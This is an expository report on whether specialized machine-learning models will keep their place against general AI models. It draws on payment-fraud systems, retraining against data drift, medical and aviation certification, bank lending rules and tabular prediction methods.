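| Gap today | General model 13× cheaper a year | General model 5× cheaper a year | General 13×, specialized 3× |
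|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 1.2 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 1,000-fold | 2.7 years | 4.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 100,000-fold | 4.5 years | 7.2 years | 7.9 years |

On these figures, even the largest gap in the worked example would close within a decade, so serving cost alone is a weak reason to expect specialized models to last indefinitely. But the shorter estimates are probably too optimistic. The benchmarks test reasoning, and part of the price decline comes from small models reaching scores that once required large ones. A company that uses a 10-billion-parameter model already has some of that saving. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, added that AI companies may be selling at a loss, in which case prices have fallen faster than costs.

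Specialized models are also getting cheaper to run, partly because they use the same chips as general models. Roodman and Bye found that the price of AI fell six times as fast as the price of computing, which implies that the price of computing falls by a factor of about 1.5 a year. That alone would extend the 4.5 years to 5.4. Better software makes both kinds of model more efficient. NVIDIA reports that new software let the same GPUs produce up to 2.7 times as many language-model tokens after six months, and LinkedIn and Kuaishou got about the same gain from rewriting their software. The threefold rate in the table is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured a long-run price trend for ranking models.

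Companies also spend the savings on better specialized models. The MLPerf recommendation model grew from 50 gigabytes to a terabyte in three years, and Meta uses faster chips to process longer user histories. Even if a general model could match today's rankers at their current cost by 2031, it would have to compete with whatever rankers companies are running by then.

### Devices without a data center

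A tractor in a remote field may have no connection, and a car traveling at 30 meters a second covers three meters during a 100-millisecond exchange with a server. Models for such machines have to run on board. Memory is becoming less of an obstacle on machines with room for a desktop graphics card. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer GPU trail frontier models by a year or less.

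But those cards draw hundreds of watts, and a battery-powered camera may have two watts available. If its chip performs $10^{12}$ usable operations per joule, it can perform $2\times10^{12}$ a second. A small object detector that needs $10^{10}$ operations per image could process 200 images a second. A 1-billion-parameter model that represents each image as 500 tokens could process two images a second, and a 10-billion-parameter model would take five seconds per image. The new test for edge devices in MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* is an object detector, YOLOv11, while the new tests for data centers include a large language model and a model that handles both images and text.

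## Behavioral data, drift and retraining, with payment fraud as the example

Cheaper computing would not give developers of general models access to a bank's records of which payments turned out to be fraudulent. They train these models mostly on text, images and code that they can collect from the internet or license. Companies that handle payments and clicks keep the records in their own databases. Privacy law and contracts limit what they can share, and they have little reason to sell records that help them compete.

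Much of this data would also mean little to an outsider. *TransactionGPT* (2025), a paper from Visa's research group, reports that a card payment has 10 to 20 basic fields, most of them categorical, and that the merchant field alone can have millions of values. Public text does not show, for example, that the merchant with a particular nine-digit code has had a run of disputes in the past few days.

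A deployed model also adds to the data. When a bank approves a payment, the cardholder later disputes it or doesn't, and the outcome becomes a label for training the next model. Ads work the same way, with clicks as the labels. Companies that serve many merchants can combine their payment records. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, Emily Sands, head of data and AI at the payments company Stripe, said that when a card is new to a merchant, there is a 92% chance that Stripe has already seen it at another.

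### Two kinds of drift

Let $x$ stand for the facts about a payment and $y$ for whether it is fraudulent. The probability of each combination is

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$$

Drift is a change in this distribution over time, and either factor on the right can change.

Suppose 2% of a bank's card payments come from abroad, and 1% of those are fraudulent. In August many customers travel, and the foreign share rises to 6%. The fraud rate among foreign payments stays at 1%, so only $P(x)$ has changed. The model's estimate for a foreign payment is still right, but the bank has three times as many foreign payments to check.

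Concept drift is a change in $P(y\mid x)$. Sands gave the example of an older kind of fraud model that counts a card's activity over the past seven days. Fraudsters who work this out can wait until the eighth day. Suppose 0.1% of payments from cards with a quiet week used to be fraudulent, and now 1% are. The payments look the same as before, but an unchanged model underestimates their risk tenfold. The bank can spot the August travelers by monitoring the inputs, but it needs new labels to detect this change in fraud risk.

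### From a payment to a new model

Companies keep up with drift by repeating a cycle:

1. The system logs each payment's inputs, score and decision. It has to store the inputs as they stood at that moment, because a count of disputes from a month later would give away the answer.
2. The bank waits for labels. The cardholder has to notice the charge and complain before the bank can file a chargeback, which reverses the payment. Sands said this takes days or months. In the meantime, engineers use weaker signals that arrive at once, such as a wrong security code.
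3. Engineers retrain the model from scratch or fine-tune it on recent payments.
4. They test it on payments from after the training period. A random split would put payments from the same attack in both sets and make the model look better than it is.
5. They release it in stages. In "shadow" mode the new model scores live payments but has no effect on them. An A/B test follows, in which it makes real decisions on some of the traffic.
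6. They monitor approval rates and the spread of scores daily, and fraud losses as the labels arrive.
7. If something goes wrong, they roll back to the previous version, which they have kept ready to run.

Because fraud labels arrive late, a bank has to trade label accuracy against recent data. If half of all disputes arrive within 30 days, a bank that retrains today will treat half of the fraud from 30 days ago as legitimate. Leaving out the last three months of transactions gives cleaner labels, but the model then learns nothing from the attacks in those months.

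### How quickly models go stale

Clicks arrive within seconds, so it is easier to measure how models age in advertising. *X-split Argus* (2026) describes a click-prediction model whose lead over the production system, measured by the error in its predicted probabilities, shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. The engineers tested gaps of up to four days between training and testing and kept every user's history up to date, so the loss came from the aging of the model itself. They now fine-tune it daily on the latest three days of outcomes, but the time needed to prepare the data and release the model still leaves it one to two days behind.

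Old inputs can also hurt performance. In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026), using a six-month-old model reduced the gain by 3.40 points, while using five-day-old user embeddings reduced it by 0.38. The paper concludes that an old model is much more damaging, but the model was out of date for far longer. Per day, the old embeddings reduced the gain by about 0.08 points and the old model by about 0.02.

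The largest decline was on an online forum, where *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tracked a classifier that predicts engagement with posts. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks without retraining. Guessing would give 0.5, so some of the patterns it had learned must have reversed. Retraining every quarter recovered much of the loss.

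*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the timing as a balance between the cost of an old model and the cost of a new one. In a simple version, each day of age adds $c$ dollars to the daily loss and each retraining costs $K$. Retraining every $T$ days then costs an average of

$$\frac{K}{T}+\frac{cT}{2}$$

a day, which is lowest when $T=\sqrt{2K/c}$. With $K$ = \$5,000 and $c$ = \$100, the best interval is ten days. If automation cut the cost of retraining to a quarter, as Drexler's account of automated development would suggest, the best interval would be five days.

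### Rare fraud and false alarms

Fraud is also rare, so even a model that detects most of it can flag more legitimate payments than fraudulent ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and a model detects 90% of them while raising false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate payments. It catches 900 frauds and flags 4,995 legitimate payments. Its precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 900/5,895, or about 15%.

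| Frauds per million payments | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Frauds caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.5% | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.5% | 1,000 | 4,995 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.5% | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

A lower false-alarm rate would triple precision, whereas catching every fraud would barely improve it. Overall accuracy is useless here because a model that approved every payment would be right 99.9% of the time.

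The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. For some suspicious payments, Stripe asks the cardholder to confirm the purchase with the bank instead of declining the payment. According to Sands, fraud fell by an average of 30% among US checkout users. Confirming takes an honest customer a few seconds, so the company can accept more false alarms.

### Stripe's payments model

Businesses processed \$1.4 trillion through Stripe in 2024. In May 2025 Stripe announced the Payments Foundation Model, a domain model trained on tens of billions of transactions. The model was not certain to work. The Stack quotes Gautam Kedia, who leads applied machine learning at Stripe, as saying that payments resemble language in their order and structure but have fewer distinct tokens and fewer rules akin to grammar.

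According to Sands, engineers trained the first version by hiding parts of the payment data and having the model fill them in, much as Google did with BERT. They then trained it to place similar payments close together. The inputs include card details, the merchant's category, the internet address, and activity for the card, device and merchant over the last few minutes or transactions. The model outputs an embedding for each payment or short sequence of payments.

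Another model or rule has to turn that embedding into a decision. Engineers can train a small classifier on the embeddings that runs within the tens of milliseconds available during a payment. They can also add the embedding as an extra input to one of Stripe's hundreds of existing production models. Sands said this didn't always help models that teams had been improving for six years, though some newer ones improved immediately. She also said that the embeddings cut the time to build a new model from a quarter to a weekend.

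Stripe's best-known result is on card testing, in which criminals make tiny payments to see which stolen card numbers still work. They might hide a few hundred such payments among a large retailer's hundreds of thousands of real ones. A single 50-cent payment looks ordinary, but 200 nearly identical requests, arriving about every 40 seconds from changing addresses, form a cluster in the embedding space. Sands said that detection at large merchants rose from 59% to 97%. Stripe's announcement gives the increase as 64%, which is the relative change.

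Before using the new model to block payments, Stripe used it to find likely card testing, and human experts checked the results. Engineers then retrained the older task model on the corrected labels, and Sands said that model started doing "way better". Some of the gap between the two kinds of model may therefore have come from poor labels. Sands didn't say whether the 59% was measured before or after this correction.

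Neither the announcement nor the interview gives the false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal for such rare events. Suppose a retailer has 300,000 payments, of which 500 are card tests, and the model catches 97% of the tests, or 485. Its precision is 24% if it also flags 0.5% of the real purchases, but 94% if it flags only 0.01% of them. Stripe also hasn't said how large the model is or how it counts attacks that nobody noticed. *TransactionGPT* cites Stripe as an example of companies that disclose "vague or incomplete information".

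Figures for Stripe as a whole are even weaker evidence of how well the model works. NVIDIA's *Why Financial Institutions Are Converging on Transaction Foundation Models* credits Stripe with blocking close to \$112 billion in fraud in a year and reducing fraud rates by an average of 38%. But according to Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing*, its defenses also include limits on request rates, CAPTCHAs and ongoing reviews.

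### A randomized test at Ant International

The payments company Ant International has published a much more informative test. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a domain model that has about 7 billion parameters and uses about 1.7 billion of them for any one task. The model combines transaction histories, tabular data and a graph of connections between users. From June to October 2026, Ant randomly assigned payments to this model or to one of two production models: a set of boosted trees that engineers refit periodically, and a neural network for tabular data.

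For the first eight weeks, all three models ran in shadow mode, and Ant measured how much of the fraud fell within the 0.5% of payments that each model scored as riskiest. In the second stage, the models made real decisions, and each could intervene on 0.5% of payments.

| Model | Share of fraud in riskiest 0.5% (shadow stage) | Chargeback rate (live stage) |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 7.39% | baseline |
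| Neural network for tabular data | 16.52% | 12.66% lower |
| Domain model | 29.79% | 28.28% lower |

Ant's headline figure is a 37.88% reduction in losses compared with the boosted trees, across all the payment businesses in the evaluation. The live card-payment result is smaller, and falls to 26% after an adjustment for payment dates. The live chargeback rate was about 18% lower than with the neural network. All three models would still annoy many honest customers. If 1,000 of a million payments were fraudulent, the domain model would catch 298 of them among its 5,000 interventions, a precision of 6%.

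Ant counted outcomes that arrived by October 25, 11 days after the live stage ended. Many disputes over payments from the last weeks had probably not arrived yet. The missing disputes affect the results for all three models, and could change how they compare if each model misses different kinds of fraud that take different amounts of time to be reported.

Han and colleagues also tested how the model performs with fewer labels. At two groups of merchants, the pretrained model with a quarter of the labels caught more fraud than the same design trained on all the labels without pretraining. The benefit was largest at AlipayHK, a Hong Kong payment business with only 732 fraudulent examples for training. There, the pretrained model with a tenth of the labels put 28% of fraud in the riskiest 0.5%, compared with 10% for the model without pretraining that used all the labels. Like Stripe, Ant does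 not disclose the detailed architecture or how it built its training data, but it does report the experiment and the intervention budget.

### Other banks and card networks

JPMorgan has built one model that detects fraud, predicts whether a payment will be authorized, and decides when to retry a failed one. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* (2026) reports that the bank trained it on up to 400 billion tokens of transaction data. Compared with the bank's task-specific models, it improved card-fraud detection by up to 85.5%, fraud detection on ACH transfers (payments between US bank accounts) by 27.4%, and retry predictions by 22.8%. If the first figure refers to the share of fraud caught, the old model must have caught less than 54% of card fraud, since no detection rate can exceed 100%.

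Visa's results show that transaction histories alone are not enough. TransactionGPT beat Visa's production model by 22% on a confidential measure of anomaly detection, but simpler versions without the roughly 400 inputs engineers had designed for the task did about 90% worse than the production model. *TREASURE* (Yeh and Saini, 2025) reports a 111% improvement over production systems for another Visa model, which can either detect abnormal payments itself or supply embeddings to other models.

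Mastercard is at an earlier stage. It maintains thousands of models for different markets, uses and customers. Flinter (2026) writes in *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model* that a single transaction model could significantly reduce that number. For cybersecurity, however, Mastercard plans hybrid systems that keep its current models.

### How durable the advantage is

Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Sands, finds it hard to imagine anyone except a few of the largest technology companies competing with Stripe. Better models attract more merchants, who bring more data for the next model. Yet by November 2026 Visa, JPMorgan and Ant had reported gains from their own transaction models. So had the British fintech company Revolut, which according to *CADENCE* (2026) trained one on 24 billion events from 26 million users. These are all very large companies, so their success is better evidence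 that size helps than that Stripe has a lasting lead.

A larger log can also preserve mistakes. Suppose a model estimates that 5% of payments from a certain country are fraudulent, when the true rate is 0.5%, and the bank declines them all. Declined payments can't lead to chargebacks, so the bank never gets the labels that would correct the error. If it lets through a random 2,000 of these payments, it should see about 10 frauds instead of the 100 the model predicted, but it has to bear the losses from those frauds. The bank can also get this information by asking customers to confirm suspicious payments, which often costs less.

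The bank could also put its private data into a general model's prompt. Fifty past payments at 20 tokens each come to 1,000 tokens. Under the assumptions of the earlier cost example, a language model with 10 billion parameters would need $2\times10^{13}$ operations to process them, or about 70 milliseconds on one accelerator. Stripe handles about 50,000 payments a minute, so it would need about 56 accelerators, costing about \$1 million a year. That cost is small for a company of Stripe's size, but 70 milliseconds might be too slow.

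A prompt can include a customer's recent activity, which helps when $P(x)$ changes. It can't hold JPMorgan's 400 billion tokens, from which a model could learn how such histories relate to fraud. To teach the general model that relationship, the bank would have to fine-tune it on the bank's own labels and keep doing so as fraud changes. By the time it was in use, the model would be specialized, like LinkedIn's ranker.

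Visa fine-tuned open language models on plain-English descriptions of past payments to predict what kind of merchant a customer would pay next. The best of them, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, was less accurate than Visa's own model with 56 million, and took 85 milliseconds per prediction instead of 0.27. The task was not fraud detection. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so the accuracy result is weak evidence about current models.

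General knowledge did help Visa when engineers used a language model's embeddings of merchant-category descriptions as a starting point, which increased TransactionGPT's lead over the production model from 19.2% to 22.5%. By contrast, *CADENCE* reports that adding a pretrained text model at Revolut made essentially no difference to predictions of which subscription payments would recur.

So far, task models in payments face stronger competition from domain models than from general models. Domain models also learn from private data, but they share that training across tasks. Ant's results suggest that one business's data can partly replace another's. With a tenth of the labels, fraud detection for one merchant group improved more from pretraining on the other group's longer histories than from pretraining on its own.

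## Certification and validation in safety-critical and regulated uses

Ant International let its new fraud model decide on real payments after eight weeks in shadow mode. But a company that makes software for setting insulin doses has to convince a regulator before selling it, and may have to do so again when it changes the software. People often expect this requirement to protect specialized models from replacement, because a regulator can check a model that does one thing more easily than one that can do almost anything.

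### What an approval needs

UpDoc is an app that guides adults with type 2 diabetes through changes in their insulin dose. A language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, according to the law firm Steptoe in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the app in December 2025, and its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes what the company had to provide.

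Certification begins with an intended use. UpDoc, for example, is a prescription product that gives insulin instructions under a plan that a doctor has entered, and people with type 1 diabetes should not use it. A company can write an equally narrow label for a chatbot, but the chatbot will still answer a question about chest pain unless engineers find a way to stop it.

The inputs also need limits. A form with a whole-number glucose reading from 20 to 600 and ten yes-or-no questions has about 600,000 possible inputs, and a computer can test them all. A 20-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has $10^{80}$ possible wordings, and although most are nonsense, nobody can list the ones that make sense.

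Traceability means that engineers can follow each requirement from the intended use to the software that implements it and the test that checks it. In conventional software, a rule such as "do not raise the dose after a low reading" corresponds to a few lines of code. In a neural network, engineers can link the rule to a test, but not to any particular part of the network. This is true of both small X-ray classifiers and language models, but free text also adds uncertainty about which answers count as correct. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, criticizes the FDA for not explaining how developers of generative devices should write the requirements used to set pass marks.

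The test set should resemble the patients who will use the device and the situations they will use it in. UpDoc's testing included usability studies with patients who varied in their experience of technology and of managing diabetes. The company can check the dose formula separately. The conversation is harder to test, because a patient might say "one-eighty before breakfast, or maybe that was yesterday", and a correct formula would then use the wrong reading. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) identifies extracting the right facts as the main risk in such a design.

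Finally, the maker has to control changes. A predetermined change control plan lists the changes a company may make without a new submission and the tests they must pass. UpDoc's plan allows new languages, newly approved insulins and new sources of glucose data, among other things. Every update must pass all of its tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. A company that rents a language model may not control when the supplier changes it. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that a third-party model can affect what a device refuses to answer and how it formats its output.

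### How many trials a safety claim takes

If a model fails independently with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, testers need enough clean trials to make that chance 5% or less:

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs.

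The same rule applies to every kind of model, but the time needed for each trial varies. The table is based on the assumptions that a computer can compare 100 classifier outputs per second with stored labels and that an expert needs five minutes to judge a written answer.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Computer check of labels | Expert reading of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 seconds | 25 hours |
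| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 seconds | 250 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 8 hours | 125 working years |

Someone has to label the examples used to test a classifier, but the company can reuse those labels to test the next version. A new language model writes new answers, which have to be graded again. Engineers can have a second language model do the grading. If it misses a random tenth of the failures, they need about 11% more trials to compensate. If it consistently misses a kind of error that the first model makes, extra trials don't help.

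Extra trials also do not fix an unrepresentative test set. If one live case in 1,000 is of a type missing from the test set, and the model gets all of those cases wrong, its real failure rate is at least one in 1,000, even after 3 million error-free trials.

### The Swedish mammography trial

When a model does a bounded task, researchers can test it in ordinary use and wait for the outcome. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, they randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to AI-supported reading of their X-rays or to the standard reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer's January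 2026 report.

Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. These cancers are rare. If two women in 1,000 had one, each group would have about 106 cases, and chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 14%.

Most of the extra cancers found by AI-supported screening would probably not have come to light before the next screening. For every 100 cancers in the standard group, screening caught about 74, and the other 26 appeared later as interval cancers. A 12% reduction gives 23 interval cancers in an AI group of the same size. If these were 19.5% of its cancers, the group had about 118 in all, and screening caught 95. The AI group therefore had about 21 more cancers caught by screening, but only three fewer interval cancers. Finding the extra cancers early may save lives,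 or it may lead to treatment of some that would never have caused harm.

### Medical devices

Few approved devices have evidence this good. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 FDA-cleared devices to registered prospective trials. The three in the title are the ones whose makers or researchers measured outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older product. UpDoc was compared with an earlier insulin-dosing system, and its FDA summary marks clinical studies as "not applicable". Language models therefore have to fit a function that the FDA already knows how to check, but they don't need evidence as strong as the Swedish trial's.

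A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that the FDA authorized 1,430 of these before the end of 2025, and that growth was concentrated in specialties that rely on images. The FDA warns that its public list is incomplete because staff find the devices mainly by searching summaries for AI-related terms. The agency plans to explore ways to tag devices that use foundation models, including language models.

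Accounts differ on whether any authorized device uses a language model. The same spokesperson said that the FDA had not authorized a generative AI device. UpDoc's makers advertise it as the first cleared software with patient-facing language models, but the FDA's summary of the December clearance mentions only a "Conversation Service". Innolitics, a consultancy, wasn't sure whether the company's June 2026 announcement was about that clearance or a newer one. The spokesperson and the company could both be right if the FDA classifies UpDoc by its dose calculator and treats the conversation as a way of entering data. Either way, there is no public record of the FDA authorizing a language model to make the medical decision itself.

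Europe has gone further in at least one case, approving a decision-support tool for clinicians as a moderate-risk device in 2025. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the tool, Prof. Valmed, which uses an OpenAI model to search a curated database of guidelines and published literature. Its makers therefore restricted the sources it searches but not the wording of its answers.

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate generative devices. One idea is to assess them somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by evidence from clinical use. That evidence might come from a trial, past cases or shadow deployment. The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the FDA has made this offer before but has been reluctant to act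 on it.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper and changes no policy. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency had received hundreds of comments by the time the comment period closed in October. Formal guidance could take years, but devices may not have to wait for it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the first change control plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorized them.

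### Aircraft

Aviation regulators require failure rates too low for any test program to demonstrate. On a large airliner, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which by convention means a probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour. By the 3/p rule, testing this directly would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop for about 340 years.

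Engineers combine parts whose failure rates they can support with evidence. For example, if a vision model that locates the runway fails once in 10,000 hours, and a conventional monitor misses one in 100,000 of those failures, undetected failures occur once in a billion hours, provided the monitor's misses are independent of what made the model fail. About 30,000 hours of testing without a failure would support the vision model's failure rate. The monitor can check a runway position against satellite navigation, but a monitor would have no similar check for a paragraph of advice.

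The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to define an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a model has to work. For the runway model, these might be daylight, certain weather and a range of distances. Conventional aviation software follows a V-shaped process, in which engineers break requirements down into code and then test from the code back up to the requirements. EASA's W-shaped version adds a second cycle for collecting data, training the model and verifying what it learned. EASA (2024) published a research project that examined three weak points in this process: whether the data are representative, whether performance will carry over to new inputs, and whether small disturbances can disrupt the model's output.

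Most of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) material on machine learning is still guidance. Its second concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or cooperates with them, and in June 2026 the agency proposed a third version that adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation. EASA proposed its first formal rules in November 2025 but had not yet responded to comments on them by September 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the rules to individual parts of aviation.

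The industry's own standard is also late. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, formed in 2019, is writing a guide to developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning (ARP6983/ED-324). Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but that month EUROCAE (2026) still listed the guide as under development in its annual report.

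The draft rules don't exclude language models. EASA's September conference included research on them, and one of the AI projects shown there was a cockpit system that helps crews compare options. Its maker, Kairós, says the pilot still makes the decision.

### Banks and refused loans

Banks can put most models into use without a regulator's approval, except those that calculate how much capital a bank must hold. Supervisors expect banks to check their models themselves. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator set the pattern with guidance that banks should keep an inventory of their models, document the purpose and limits of each, and have people who didn't build a model test it and compare its predictions with outcomes. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied similar principles since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital.

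These checks suit models with numerical output. If a fraud model gives each of 10,000 payments a 1% risk of fraud, about 100 should turn out to be fraudulent. A language model's summary of a loan file has no such outcome to compare it with. When US regulators revised their guidance in April 2026, they left generative AI and AI agents outside its scope, so the guidance constrains general models less than older ones.

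The rule is stricter in lending. A US lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific main reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them, and a low score doesn't count as a specific reason. Suppose a simple scorecard has a pass mark of 600, successful applicants average 645, and a refused applicant scores 560. The 85-point gap between the applicant and that average might consist of 45 points for high card balances, 30 for missed payments and 10 for a short credit history. The lender can then give the first two as its main reasons.

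A language model could write an equally plausible letter, but the reasons it generated might not be the ones behind its decision. It might cite card balances because refusal letters often do. The bank could check by changing the balances and running the application again. If the model's risk estimate stayed the same, the stated reason was wrong. Large neural networks trained only on loan records are also hard to explain, so the rule favors simple models more than it favors specialized ones. A bank can still use a language model to read payslips if it uses a scorecard to make the decision.

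### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also regulates by use. It classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but exempts the detection of financial fraud. High-risk systems must have risk management, suitable data, documentation, logs and human oversight. A company that adapts a general model to score loan applicants has the same duties as the provider of a high-risk system built for that purpose. For aviation, EASA is writing the Act's high-risk requirements into its own rules.

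The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these requirements to take effect on August 2, 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, and on August 2, 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

### Whether approval keeps models narrow

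Approval keeps products narrow, but one model can support many approved uses. In January 2026 the medical software company Aidoc (2026) announced FDA clearance for 11 new uses of a single foundation model, on top of three already cleared. In September the FDA cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray detector, which is also built on a foundation model (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). These clearances fit Drexler's expectation of bounded services but do not support his expectation that distinct systems would provide them, since Aidoc could serve 14 uses with one model.

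The FDA's August paper takes the same approach to language models. Covington reports that a device's manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished product, whoever built the underlying model. Foundation model developers could file confidential information about their models with the FDA for device makers to cite. But as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains, such a filing would not authorize the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

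People use general models for medical purposes without any regulatory approval. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users said they had used one for mental health. Steptoe notes that OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, yet the FDA has not authorized any AI device for mental health. The approval process in this field has delayed specialized products more than general ones, because a company needs clearance to advertise a treatment but not to offer a general chatbot. Illinois banned therapy by AI under state law in August 2025, and Rhode Island did the same in June 2026.

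Regulators can also change which products need approval. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* describes 2026 guidance under which some software that predicts a patient's risk no longer counts as a regulated device, if it doesn't analyze medical images and meets other conditions. A separate FDA pilot lets makers sell some products without prior authorization while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone.

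Companies may also widen the language model's role gradually. Steptoe expects UpDoc's successors to give the model a little more of the decision with each submission. Radiology is a likely place for this because the FDA has given several tools that draft X-ray reports "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. The latest was Harrison.ai's tool, which received the status in November, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). A report can mention anything visible in the image, so it is far more open-ended than an insulin dose or a mark on an X-ray.

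## Predictions from business tables: boosted trees and tabular foundation models

A lender's loan book, an insurer's claims and a retailer's customer list are all tables, with one row per case and one column per fact. Gradient-boosted trees have long been the usual way to make predictions from such tables, and they were the most common type of model in the British financial survey of 2024. Tabular foundation models are now a serious competitor, and can make predictions from a new table without further training.

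### How boosted trees learn

A decision tree sorts rows by asking questions about their columns, such as whether a customer has paid late before, and gives every row in a group the same prediction. One small tree is a crude predictor, so gradient boosting adds up hundreds of them. The algorithm starts from a constant, usually the average outcome, and measures the error on each row. It fits a small tree to those errors, adds a fraction of the tree's output to the prediction, and repeats the process with the errors that remain:

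$$F_m(x)=F_{m-1}(x)+\nu\,h_m(x)$$

Here $F_m$ is the prediction after $m$ trees, $h_m$ is the newest tree, and $\nu$ is the learning rate, the fraction of each tree's output that the algorithm adds to the prediction. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, the algorithm fits each tree to the slope (gradient) of the penalty instead of the plain error.

Suppose a company wants to predict how many days late customers will pay their invoices. It has four past invoices, paid an average of 10 days late, and uses a learning rate of 0.5.

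| Customer paid late before? | Invoice size | Actual days late | Start | After tree 1 | After tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Small | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| No | Large | 8 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Yes | Small | 12 | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Yes | Large | 20 | 10 | 13 | 15 |

The starting errors are −10, −2, 2 and 10. Payment history separates them best, so the first tree outputs −6 for customers who have always paid on time and 6 for the others. Adding half of this output moves the predictions to 7 and 13 days and reduces the average error from 6 days to 4. Invoice size best separates the remaining errors, so the second tree outputs −4 for small invoices and 4 for large ones. Adding half of that reduces the average error to 3 days. With a learning rate of 1, the two trees would have fitted these invoices perfectly, but smaller steps make the model less likely to fit noise in individual rows.

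Trees suit business tables for several reasons. A tree uses only the order of the values in a numerical column, so it can combine income in dollars, age in years and a yes-or-no field without rescaling them. It can also learn a sudden jump, such as a risk of default that triples once a payment is 30 days overdue. A neural network built from smooth functions usually needs more data to do the same. Useless columns do little harm, because the algorithm picks the question that reduces the error most, and a column of random numbers rarely provides it.

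The best-known programs are XGBoost (which began at the University of Washington), LightGBM (from Microsoft) and CatBoost (from the Russian company Yandex), and all three are free.

### How TabPFN predicts

TabPFN, which came out of the University of Freiburg and now belongs to the company Prior Labs, does most of its learning in advance. Its developers generate millions of artificial tables, each with its own random rules for how the columns affect one another and the outcome. They hide the outcomes of some rows and train a transformer to predict them from the others. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, explain that the trained network approximates

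$$p(y_*\mid x_*,D)$$

A tabular foundation model estimates the probability of each outcome $y_*$ for a new row $x_*$, given a table $D$ of rows whose outcomes are known. For example, a bank gives the model its past loans and new applications together, and the model predicts the outcome of each application in one pass without changing its parameters.

According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the model first compresses each row into a list of numbers. It then compares the rows with known outcomes to one another, and each new row to all of them. For yes-or-no questions, the prediction is a weighted average of the known outcomes. If four past loans get weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first and last defaulted, the predicted probability of default is 60%. The real model averages over every row with a known outcome and over several sets of weights.

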